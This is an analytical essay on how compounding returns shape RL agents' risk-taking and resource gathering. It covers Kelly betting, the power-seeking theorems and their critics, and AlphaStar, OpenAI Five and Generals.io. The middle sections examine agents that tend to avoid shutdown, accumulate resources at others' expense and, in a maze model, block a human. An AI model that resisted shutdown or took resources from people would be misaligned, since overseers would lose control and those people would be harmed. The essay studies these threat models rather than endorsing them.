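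After two rounds the agent has 225, 90, 90 or 36 coins, with equal probability. The average is 110.25, but three of the four outcomes are below 100. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, in either order. A typical long run has about as many wins as losses, so the agent's wealth shrinks by about 10% every two rounds, or about 5% per round. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about 13,150 coins, but the median is about half a coin, and only 14% of agents have more than they started with.

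Staking less changes the typical result. If the agent stakes a fraction F of its wealth, one win and one loss multiply that wealth by

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F².

The two-round multiplier is largest where its slope, 0.1 − 0.4F, is zero, at F = 0.25. It is then 1.0125, or growth of about 0.6% per round. At F = 0.5 the wins and losses cancel out, and at any higher stake the typical agent gets poorer.

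The stake of 25% is the Kelly stake, named after John Kelly, who derived the rule in 1956. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, give a general formula for gambles with two outcomes:

Kelly stake = expected gain per coin staked / (proportion won × proportion lost)

Here that is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25.

An agent whose reward is its final wealth should nevertheless stake everything, because its expected wealth after T rounds is 100 × (1 + 0.05F)ᵀ, which rises with F however long the game lasts. After 100 rounds, more than half of that expected wealth comes from runs with at least 71 wins, which happen about once in 62,000 attempts. The agent gives these runs their full weight when choosing how much to stake, even though it will almost certainly never experience one.

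If the reward is the logarithm of final wealth, halving the wealth costs as much as doubling it gains. The expected reward after T rounds is then

log 100 + (T/2) × log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²),

which is highest at the Kelly stake for every T. When returns were safe, a logarithmic reward still allowed a very patient agent to invest nearly everything. With this gamble it cuts the best stake from 100% to 25%.

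### What trained agents did with the gamble

Baumann and colleagues used PPO, a standard RL algorithm, to train agents that chose their own stake in the gamble. They ran the trained policy 100 times, for 1,000 rounds each time. When the reward was the change in wealth, the median agent ended with 0.00025 coins, roughly what a constant stake of 69% would produce. These agents were reckless by Kelly's standard, but they bet less than would have maximized their expected reward. When the reward was the change in the logarithm of wealth, the median was 5,645 coins. The exact Kelly stake would have given about 49,800, so these agents did not find the best policy either.

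The agents trained on plain wealth also had a lower mean over those 100 runs, at 115 coins against 15,883. But over a million runs, the mean for the plain-wealth policy rose to about 48,000. Its expected wealth was higher, but 100 runs were too few to show this. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to value risky stakes from a few lucky episodes among the 100,000 used in training.

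Verbruggen and colleagues found that agents can also become cautious without any change to the reward. Their agents chose what share of their wealth to put into an investment that either tripled or lost 80% of its value. At even odds, an agent maximising expected wealth should invest everything, whereas the Kelly stake is 37.5%. Agents trained on single rounds came close to investing all or nothing, depending on the odds. When the chosen share applied for up to 20 rounds before the reward was given, agents moved towards the Kelly stake.

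Verbruggen and colleagues present this as learning the optimal policy, but the agents got worse at maximising their expected reward. The reward was still the gain in wealth, and investing everything still maximises its expected value over 20 rounds. The agents probably got worse because the huge wins that make up most of the average became too rare to learn from. An agent may therefore learn restraint only because its training was too short to include such wins, and a longer or luckier training run could undo that restraint.

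Other researchers change the objective itself. In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) combine expected reward with an estimate of the growth rate along a single run, weighted by a setting between 0 and 1. Baumann and colleagues report in a 2026 review that an agent using only the growth rate learned a winning stake in the gamble, but that researchers have so far tried such methods only in simple environments. All of this work has Baumann or Verbruggen as an author, so the studies are not independent.

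### The dispute over ergodicity

A process is ergodic when the average over one very long run equals the average over many separate runs at a single moment. The gamble is not ergodic, because the average over many agents grows while almost every individual agent loses. The physicist Peters argues in *The ergodicity problem in economics* that economists have overlooked this difference. Peters thinks that someone whose wealth grows by multiplication should maximise its growth rate over time, and that this explains much of the caution economists attribute to psychology. A mathematical result supports this argument. According to *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023), an agent that maximises its growth rate will almost certainly pull ahead of all others if the game goes on long enough.

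Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about long runs. It ranks probability distributions by the average utility a person assigns to the outcomes, and it applies equally to a choice made only once. They also give a counterexample to choosing by average growth rate. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides the money by 1,000 each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent at the end. Process B multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by a number with 200,000 zeros. Process A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare disaster is so extreme. Yet B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving the person with $10 million, and virtually everyone would choose it.

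The counterexample depends on having only three rounds. Over 100,000 rounds, process B's disaster would almost certainly happen. Growth rate is a good guide only when the same gamble repeats many times, so Doctor and colleagues are right that it can't serve as a universal rule.

The designer of a trained agent settles much of this by choosing the reward. If the reward is final wealth, an agent that stakes everything is pursuing its objective correctly, though its owner may regret having set that objective. Which objective makes sense also depends on the owner's circumstances. Suppose an owner runs 100 copies of the agent, each betting on its own coin, and divides their total wealth equally among them after every round. Wins and losses then largely cancel within each round, and the typical total grows by about 4.9% per round even if every copy stakes everything. Sharing gives no protection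 if all the copies bet on the same coin.

### Haste or caution

Compounding returns favour grabbing resources early when room to expand is scarce, early positions last, and the agent can survive a bad result. They favour caution when losses are proportional to holdings or end the run, provided that the agent has a long time horizon or its reward levels off as its holdings grow.

These conditions can have opposite effects in the same environment. Pre-emption works because the firm cannot resell its capital, but this also leaves the firm stuck with that capital when demand falls. Ruble finds that as prices become more volatile, the value of waiting outweighs the motive to pre-empt rivals, and the firm delays investing.

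Competition can also make a bad gamble worth taking. Suppose one agent stakes everything on each coin toss, another makes the Kelly stake on the same tosses, and whoever is richer at the end wins a prize. The reckless agent wins 38% of 10-round contests but only 4% of 100-round ones. With many contestants, the short contest favours risk even more. If 1,000 agents stake everything on separate coins for 10 rounds, there is a 62% chance that at least one wins every toss and finishes with 58 times its starting wealth. A Kelly bettor with the same luck would finish with only 3.2 times its starting wealth. If a developer keeps only the richest agent from such a contest, that agent will usually be a reckless one.

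## What the power-seeking theorems say about accumulating resources

Growth theory starts from a known reward, while the power-seeking theorems describe what agents tend to do when their reward is unknown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in certain environments most possible rewards make it optimal to keep options open. They also suggested, but did not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

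### Power as a number

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they call their measure of it POWER. An environment has a finite set of states, and a goal is a reward function R that gives each state a number. For an agent in state s,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent with goal R can expect from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns their total into an average reward per step. The researcher chooses which goals to average over. A common choice is to give every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

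With that choice, an agent stuck forever in a shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If it can choose among n states and cares only about where it ends up, its POWER is n/(n + 1).

### What "most rewards" means

Turner and colleagues take a reward function and rearrange its values among the states in every possible way. They say an action tends to be optimal if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of the rearranged versions favour that action as favour the alternative.

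Suppose that actions A and B lead to different parts of an environment and that, after some relabelling of states, everything the agent could do after B is among the things it could do after A. Turner and colleagues prove that A then tends to be optimal. Each version of the reward that favours B has its own partner that favours A, made by swapping rewards between the two parts, so at least as many versions favour A as favour B.

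This result holds for every γ, but the match between the two parts must be exact, including the timing. A looser condition is enough when γ = 1, which here means the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. Then only the states where the agent ends up matter, and it tends to head for the larger set of them. Designers often model shutdown as a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it.

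The optimal action doesn't always lead to the most POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example where seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. POWER is an average, so a few goals that do extremely well in a state can raise it, while the theorem counts every goal equally.

### A ladder of wealth

Suppose an agent starts with 1 coin, and its coins double each time it invests them. A shop sells eight items, at prices from 1 to 8 coins. At each step the agent must either invest everything or buy one item, which it keeps forever. Once it has 8 coins, it must buy. Each item has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 1, so only the item it buys counts.

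For half of the possible goals, the best item is one of the four most expensive, so the agent must reach 8 coins. A quarter of the goals require 4 coins, and an eighth require 2. For the remaining eighth, the best item is the 1-coin item, which the agent can buy immediately. Seven in eight goals therefore require some investment, but only half require the maximum.

The agent's POWER is 8/9 at every level of wealth because it can still reach all eight items. If coins could not grow, its POWER would be 1/2 with 1 coin, 2/3 with 2, 4/5 with 4 and 8/9 with 8. Growth raises a poor agent's POWER by bringing more items within reach.

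The rate of growth makes no further difference. If coins grew by 10% per step, the agent would need 22 steps to reach 8 coins instead of 3, but its POWER would still be 8/9. The same would be true if it earned a wage of one coin per step with no compounding. Making it wait 1,000 steps before its first investment would not lower its POWER either. When γ = 1, the theorem therefore gives a reason for the agent to reach 8 coins eventually, but not for it to reach them early.

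With γ below 1, slow growth lowers POWER because the agent reaches the more expensive items later. At γ = 0.9, a 3-step delay reduces an item's value to 73% of its immediate value, and a 22-step delay reduces it to 10%. But the theorem that holds for every γ no longer applies to the ladder, because the timing of the rewards doesn't match. Buying the cheap item gives a reward one step sooner than any purchase after investing.

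Turner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much POWER an agent can lose by giving up holdings it can easily recover. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, an agent that can sell a warehouse in one step and buy it back in the next loses at most 0.01 POWER by selling it.

### Taking resources from others

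Neither the ladder nor Turner and colleagues' theorems include other agents. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense when γ is close to 1, but they write that they do not yet formally understand whether or when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents. On the ladder, an agent would have no use for a rival's coins once it had 8 of its own.

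An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), comes closer to the question. As *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes it, the model divides a universe into regions, and at each step an agent spends resources in them, which may yield more resources. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, every optimal plan extracts resources from it whenever the agent can put them to better use elsewhere. If the agent does care, but could lose at most c points from anything that happens there, every optimal plan extracts resources when the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

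The growth rate directly affects whether taking from others is worthwhile. Suppose the 100-coin firm, whose coins grow by 5% per step, could take one coin from a neighbour for a penalty of 50 points. A coin taken at step 1 becomes 125 coins by step 100, while a coin taken at step 50 becomes only 11. Taking the coin is worthwhile only up to step 19. Compounding can therefore make it optimal for an agent to take from others early, even if its reward penalises doing so. But this calculation assumes that the reward is linear, the penalty is fixed and the neighbour can't resist.

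### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. The condition can apply to any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some fixed swap turns every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B.

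Their example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three final outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in four. In general, if n different swaps work and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. On the ladder, swapping the reward of the cheapest item with that of any of the seven others gives the ratio of seven to one.

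The condition covers some very simple procedures. A rule that picks one of the eight items at random, whatever their rewards, will pick one that requires investment seven times in eight. But an agent that chooses at random between investing and buying at each step will invest its first coin only half the time. The result therefore depends on how the procedure chooses. A training process that hardly ever explores beyond 2 coins can't lead an agent to the 8-coin item, however large its reward. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful RL methods will be easier to retarget and therefore show stronger tendencies. This claim about future methods is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem.

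### Goals that training leaves open

Training doesn't choose goals at random, since designers reward the behaviour they want. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for this. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. They assume the agent has learned one goal from this set, each equally likely.

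The agent next enters a new situation, where it can shut down or continue. Its training never covered any of the states it can reach from there, so the training-compatible goals can assign any rewards to those states. Suppose one of these goals makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly produces another goal that fits the training equally well. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward many times, so the new goal makes it better to continue. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% with nine states.

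A longer horizon increases n. A state counts toward n only if repeated visits to it, after discounting, are worth more than one immediate visit. If the agent can stay in a state, that state can be up to 21 steps beyond the first at γ = 0.9, or 458 at γ = 0.99, and still count.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent has learned a goal and that this goal is a random draw from the set. They also assume finite states and actions, nonnegative rewards, a high discount factor γ, and a new situation that is cut off from everything in training.

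The last of these makes the theorem a poor guide to the effects of compounding returns. The proportion n/(n + 1) depends only on γ and the new situation, so the theorem gives the same prediction for an agent trained with compounding returns as for one trained where nothing grows, even if a habit of gathering resources carries over from training.

### POWER in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022), part of a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, calculated POWER for agents in small grid mazes, including one with 31 open cells. For a single agent, the calculation gave each cell random rewards between 0 and 1, found the best policy for each set of rewards, and averaged the results.

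A short-sighted agent, with γ = 0.01, had the most POWER at junctions, which were all about equally good, and the least at dead ends. For a far-sighted agent, Harris found that the highest POWER was in a few cells near the centre, and suggested that agents might compete for such places. But the colours on each map are scaled to the highest and lowest values at that γ, so small differences can look large. By Turner and colleagues' limit, neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, so a far-sighted agent loses very little POWER by standing one cell away from the best position.

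The two-agent calculations represent a human and a powerful AI with unrelated random goals. The human first learns a policy while the AI moves at random. The human's policy is then fixed, and the AI learns the best response to it. Harris and simonsdsuo reported the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all combinations of positions. A correlation of −1 would mean that one agent's POWER always falls in proportion to the other's rise.

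| Horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated. A longer horizon weakened this conflict when the agents could pass through each other and left it unchanged when they could not.

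Blocking did produce something like exclusion, in that the far-sighted AI had its highest POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This effect appeared fairly abruptly at some γ above 0.9. Harris adds, in a reply to a reader, that the AI valued being able to block the corridor but preferred to keep its own options open rather than actually block it.

Some of the conflict comes from how the calculation defines goals. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so the human's rewards change whenever the AI moves. If each agent cared only about its own position and the two could share cells, neither would affect the other. The human also never adapts to the AI. Harris describes the results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and notes that they depended fairly strongly on the policy the AI follows while the human is learning. The mazes show how agents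 can get in each other's way, but they don't show what compounding adds, because nothing in them grows.

### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that these theorems establish much less than the case for catastrophic risk needs. An agent may not pursue power even when power would help it reach its goal. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but would not rob a bank, because other things matter too. An agent might also seek some power but stop far short of disempowering humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the newer of two papers, Thorstad adds that Turner and colleagues mainly show that agents avoid shutdown, and offer no extended argument for the step from there to resource accumulation.

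The natural reply is that money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so an agent that benefits from having options will usually benefit from having more of these resources. This supports some accumulation but, as the ladder shows, not unlimited accumulation. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people may close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

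Thorstad also shows that the result of counting outcomes depends on how one describes them. If a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the same theorems imply that most goals favour entering Dreamland. The ladder has the same weakness. If the 1-coin item comes in 100 colours and each colour is a separate outcome with its own random reward, there are 107 outcomes, and 93% of goals favour spending the first coin immediately.

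Defenders can answer that a sensible agent would not care much about the colours. But they then need to know something about the agent's goals, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary. This is Thorstad's most damaging objection because it applies to the counting method itself.

A related objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on swapped versions of it. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. One can write down the reverse values, but this doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have had them. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a partial answer because it counts only goals that fit the agent's training. But it treats all of those goals as equally likely, and Thorstad expects well-chosen training to make the harmful ones much less likely.

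In the 2024 paper, Thorstad similarly argues that designers in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model could give a high weight to the region where humans live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had argued that the agent would still rearrange that region to fit its own measure of value, which may differ from what people want. In environments that reward growth, the designer's choice instead favours accumulation. For example, a developer who scores an agent by its final bank balance has already selected such a goal, so there is no need to count all the other goals the agent might have had.

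Finally, Thorstad objects that the models treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they should not. As evidence that current systems do understand, Thorstad cites a conversation with the language model GPT-4o, which was asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence of moral understanding but weak evidence about motivation, because a single answer in a conversation does not show what a model would do after long training to make a profit.

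### When more power is a clear prediction

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the claim. Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility over final outcomes and asks when a choice gives an agent more power whatever its goal. The clearest case is a choice that lets the agent improve on everything it could otherwise have achieved, in every direction. An agent with any preferences will then choose more power, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money and computing power roughly fit this description, but only with quite a bit of idealisation.

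Most real choices involve trade-offs, and often the options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, while an agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

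Whether expansion or safety gives an agent more power often depends on what the agent wants. For example, an agent that stakes all its coins may become very rich, while one that keeps half is protected from ruin.

The prediction is much more informative when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power helps with almost every goal, so an agent will seek it unless it would have to give up a lot to try or its prospects are already very good. A strategy game in which one player can take over the whole map offers something like this power within the game. A market with many strong competitors usually doesn't, and Tarsney expects the theory to predict relatively little about agents there.

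Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggested, each has complete power over the order. Power becomes competitive when agents want different things and will not give way. An argument that agents seek power therefore doesn't by itself show that they will exclude others.

### What this adds to growth theory

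Turner and colleagues cite turnpike theory as an earlier example of different aims leading to similar behaviour. The power-seeking theorems extend this idea to goals that have nothing to do with money, and to environments where nothing grows. They give some reason to expect an agent to avoid permanently losing options, even when its goal is unknown.

The extension is much less precise than growth theory. For the 100-coin firm, growth theory determines when to invest, how much and when to stop. With an unknown goal and γ = 1, the theorems determine none of these, nor whether the agent should take anything from a rival. If a designer has already chosen a reward that rises with wealth, the growth calculation is the better guide to the optimal policy.

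## What large game-playing systems learned to do

Even when the best policy is known, training may not find it. The longest training records from environments with compounding returns come from strategy games, and the best known are those of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two systems from 2018 and 2019. Their developers reported that in both systems, early agents tended to attack as soon as they could, while later ones put more effort into building up resources. If that is right, the agents did not become more aggressive as they learned to gather more resources.

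But training alone may not explain the change, because AlphaStar learned from human games and OpenAI Five earned extra reward for collecting gold. Later experiments with Generals.io, a simpler game, help show how much such choices matter.

### AlphaStar's rushes and workers

In StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on soldiers, buildings and more workers. Returns compound because each new worker gathers resources that can be spent on another, until the base has as many workers as it can use. But a player who spends everything on workers has no soldiers, and may lose to an attack in the opening minutes, called a rush.

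DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar* describes a version of the system that played one of StarCraft II's three races on a single map. The agents first learned to imitate human players. They then trained with RL for 14 days in a league, playing against each other and frozen copies of earlier agents. Each agent experienced up to 200 years of play.

Early in the league, agents favoured risky rushes with Photon Cannons (armed towers) or Dark Templars (invisible soldiers). As training went on, they dropped these rushes for other strategies, such as filling a base with more workers than usual or sacrificing two Oracles (flying raiders) to disrupt the opponent's workers.

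Commentators on AlphaStar's matches against professional players noted that it kept building workers even when this delayed its first new base. Building extra workers is reinvestment, but it isn't expansion across the map, and it is partly insurance because spare workers replace any that an enemy kills. AlphaStar's Oracle raids were aggressive, but they served to slow the opponent's growth instead of ending the game at once.

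Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) described a stronger version later that year in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained 12 agents for 44 days and regularly saved frozen copies, which gave the league almost 900 players. Three main agents, one for each race, trained against themselves and past members of the league. The other nine were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, with no discount, so a quick win was worth no more than a slow one.

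In a league like this, a rush that works only against unprepared opponents soon stops winning. Suppose a rush wins 80% of games against agents that can't yet defend and 30% against agents that can, while steady growth wins half its games against either. Rushing is the better policy until 60% of the league can defend. An agent that switches to steady growth at that point is responding to better opponents and has not necessarily become more patient. In the 44-day league, the main agents steadily improved against a set of 17 test strategies that included a cannon rush.

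DeepMind's evidence suggests that cycling between strategies was not the main reason for the change of style. Cycles are possible in StarCraft because, as in rock-paper-scissors, no strategy beats all others, so agents may abandon rushes and later return to them. But in both leagues, the mixture of agents that was hardest to exploit consisted mostly of recent ones, which would be unlikely if the league were cycling through the same strategies.

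### What human games contributed

AlphaStar could run an economy before RL began. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to imitate 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, and this alone produced agents better than 84% of human players. During RL, agents received a penalty for departing from the imitating agent's choices. In some games, they also earned extra reward for following a human build order, the sequence of the first 20 buildings and units a player had made.

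DeepMind's October 2019 post, *AlphaStar*, says that agents would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without such prior knowledge. Vinyals and colleagues tested this in a simplified setting with one map and one race. The table shows the agents' playing strength as Elo ratings, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" bot scores 418.

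| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human games | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

RL without human games produced an agent weaker than the very easy bot. We can't tell from a rating whether that agent failed at economics, at fighting or at both. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training will find a profitable investment just because one exists. A novice agent that builds extra workers but uses the income badly will get no benefit from them, so RL won't reinforce building them.

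Learning from human games can therefore explain why AlphaStar built an economy at all, but it explains less well why some agents built more workers than people usually do. The evidence for the extra workers comes from the January post and can't be confirmed from the published paper, whose chart of the units agents built during training leaves out workers.

Rushing also seems to have survived in part of the later league. People who followed AlphaStar's online games reported that its agents for the Zerg race predictably attacked early, in ways that a prepared opponent could easily stop. One commentator suggested that league training had converged on these early attacks, and that the agents for the other two races were weaker against human Zerg players because they had never practised against Zerg agents that played long games.

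The published results fit only half of this account. The Zerg agent did have the lowest rating of the three, but the other two agents showed no sign of a special weakness against human Zerg players. They won 20 of 27 games against those players and 23 of 33 against everyone else, though the samples are small and the opponents varied in strength. If the reports about the Zerg agent are accurate, even 44 days of training did not reliably lead it to grow instead of attacking early.

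### OpenAI Five's changing style

OpenAI Five learned through self-play from a random start, which avoided the problem of human examples. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and creeps, which are weak computer-controlled units. Gold buys equipment and experience improves abilities, so heroes that have earned more gold and experience can collect both faster.

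*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the final system, which the AI company OpenAI trained over ten months. The system played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. In April 2019 it beat the world champions by two games to none, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

Early in training, the agents sought large group fights instead of accumulating resources for later. If they gained an early advantage, they often won in under 20 minutes. If the other team avoided fighting, the agents fell behind and could not recover, and some of these defeats took more than 45 minutes. Later agents concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They still relied heavily on group battles when well ahead, but avoided fights and gathered resources when behind.

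The later agents had therefore learned when to gather, not just to gather more. When ahead, OpenAI Five often used its advantage before the other team could catch up, instead of continuing to grow. The final agents also used consumable items and abilities with long recharge times sooner than human players, who tend to save them in case a better opportunity comes along. A general habit of hoarding would have made the agents save them too.

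Agents in an earlier training run learned to gather resources before they learned to attack as a group, which complicates the order of events. OpenAI (2018) reported that heroes at first walked around aimlessly, but learned within several hours to farm, meaning to kill creeps for gold. After several days they were trying to steal bonuses from their opponents, and they became good at attacking as a group of five only with further training. Agents may have learned simple gathering first, then group fighting, and finally how to balance them, but the two accounts describe different runs and neither measures the full sequence.

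In the same post, OpenAI treated attacking as a more patient choice than farming, because five heroes who group up to destroy a tower give up gold they could have farmed in that time in return for control of the map later. The agents also gave unusually large amounts of early gold to support heroes, who normally get resources last. This let the team reach its full strength sooner and push for a fast win, so early acquisition was part of the same plan as early attack.

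All of this rests partly on impressions. Berner and colleagues write that the system's style is difficult to analyse rigorously, and that their description gives a general sense of comments by human players. They add that the reward they designed probably influenced that style.

### A reward for early gold

Berner and colleagues rewarded agents for intermediate steps as well as for winning, a technique called reward shaping that is meant to speed up learning. Each hero earned 0.006 points per unit of gold and 0.002 per unit of experience. A win earned each hero on the team 5 points, so 833 gold was worth as much to a hero as winning.

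Compounding created a problem for this scheme. Heroes become so powerful late in the game that they collect rewards much faster than at the start, and training would have concentrated on the late game and neglected the opening. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward, except the one for winning or losing, by

0.6^(t/10)

where t is the number of minutes since the game began. After 30 minutes, gold earned only 22% of its original reward, and a hero needed about 3,860 gold to match the reward for a win. Gold at the start of the game was worth 4.6 times as much as gold half an hour later.

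The reward for collecting gold gave agents a reason to collect it early that had nothing to do with growth, because doing so would have earned them more reward even if gold had bought nothing. The reward also didn't fall when a hero spent or lost the gold.

OpenAI intervened in other ways too. At one stage the agents tended to move as a group of five along one of the three paths, or lanes, between the bases. This brought higher rewards in the short term, but the team lost the resources in the other lanes. Berner and colleagues responded by assigning heroes to random lanes during training and penalising them for leaving. A later test suggested that this had made little difference to the agents' skill. The system also didn't learn which equipment to invest in, because fixed scripts chose each hero's purchases.

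In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded agents only for winning or losing. These agents learned much more slowly than agents with the shaped reward, but they reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where a simple scripted bot scores about 100 and the system that beat the world champions scores 254. People who watched the games thought these agents played the opening worse but had learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

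That is what we would expect if the reward for gold had taught the agents to play the opening well. The experiment can't establish this, because it also lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour. Still, it weakens any claim that OpenAI Five learned to gather resources only because gathering helps to win.

### Longer horizons

Berner and colleagues also tested the effect of the horizon on its own. They expressed it in game time by multiplying the effective horizon in steps by 0.133 seconds, the length of each step. They started with a skilled agent, trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993), because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead.

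They then resumed training with several horizons, the longest between 6 and 12 minutes. For comparison, one copy continued at 180 seconds. They measured how often each agent beat the agent as it was when training resumed. The win rate rose with the horizon, but the gains were smaller at the longest horizons.

Lengthening the horizon from 180 seconds to 12 minutes raises the weight of a win ten minutes away from about 4% to about 43% of the weight of an immediate win. The experiment therefore supports one part of the learning claim, that RL can use rewards thousands of steps away when the discount factor gives them weight.

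A longer horizon was not always necessary, however. Berner and colleagues later trained a second system from scratch in the final version of the environment. Its horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, whereas OpenAI Five's had reached 840, yet it beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games.

A higher win rate does not show that the agents gathered more resources, since a longer horizon might equally have improved their defence or the timing of their attacks.

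### Generals.io with and without a reward for land

Generals.io has much simpler rules and makes the link between land and growth explicit. Each player has a base, called a general, and loses if an enemy army captures it. The general produces one army unit every two turns, and each ordinary cell the player owns produces one every 50 turns.

A player must leave one unit on an empty cell to take it. The cell produces a replacement within 50 turns, or almost at once if the player takes it just before the next round of production. A neutral castle takes 40 to 50 units to capture and then produces one unit every two turns, so replacing those units takes 80 to 100 turns. During that time the player has a smaller army and is easier to attack.

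Growth in this game does not stay proportional for long. A player can move only one group of units per turn, so they can take at most 50 cells between two rounds of land production. Once a player owns about 25 cells, the land and the general together produce 50 units in that time, enough to take a new empty cell every turn. More land beyond that still means a larger army, but it can't speed up expansion into empty cells.

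In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent first on games by strong human players and then through self-play. When the reward depended only on winning or losing, the agent quickly became aggressive, spending most of its time gathering an army and making attacks that experienced players could fend off. More self-play did not move this agent from attack to growth, so the shift reported for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five does not always occur.

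Straka and Schmid then added a reward for having more land, units and castles than the opponent. The agent began to build an advantage and avoid unnecessary risks, and it won 71.9% of its games against the version that had learned from wins and losses alone.

The form of this extra reward is important. Straka and Schmid gave every position a score φ, which is higher when the agent holds more than its opponent. For a move from position s to position s′, the agent received

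γφ(s′) − φ(s)

in addition to any reward for winning or losing. With γ = 1, an agent that gains ten cells and then loses them again receives a bonus and pays it all back. Straka and Schmid note that this type of shaping does not change which policies are optimal. Building up land and armies was therefore already the stronger way to play against the aggressive agent, and the extra reward helped training to find it. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on the same idea, but they write that its guarantees do not apply to Dota 2. OpenAI Five's reward may have changed what was optimal as well as what was easy to learn.

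A newer agent, described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), learned from a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost, not on land. It started from a random policy and used no human games. Training took seven days on four GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours, compared with 36 for the 2025 agent. The new agent ranked first on the public one-on-one ladder in ten consecutive weeks and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

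With better methods and much more training, an agent can therefore learn to play excellently in a game where growth matters when it is rewarded only for winning or losing, not for growth. But win rates don't measure how much land the agent took, or how early. Researchers could compare expansion at different stages of training using the game's public scoreboard, which lists each player's land and army on every turn.

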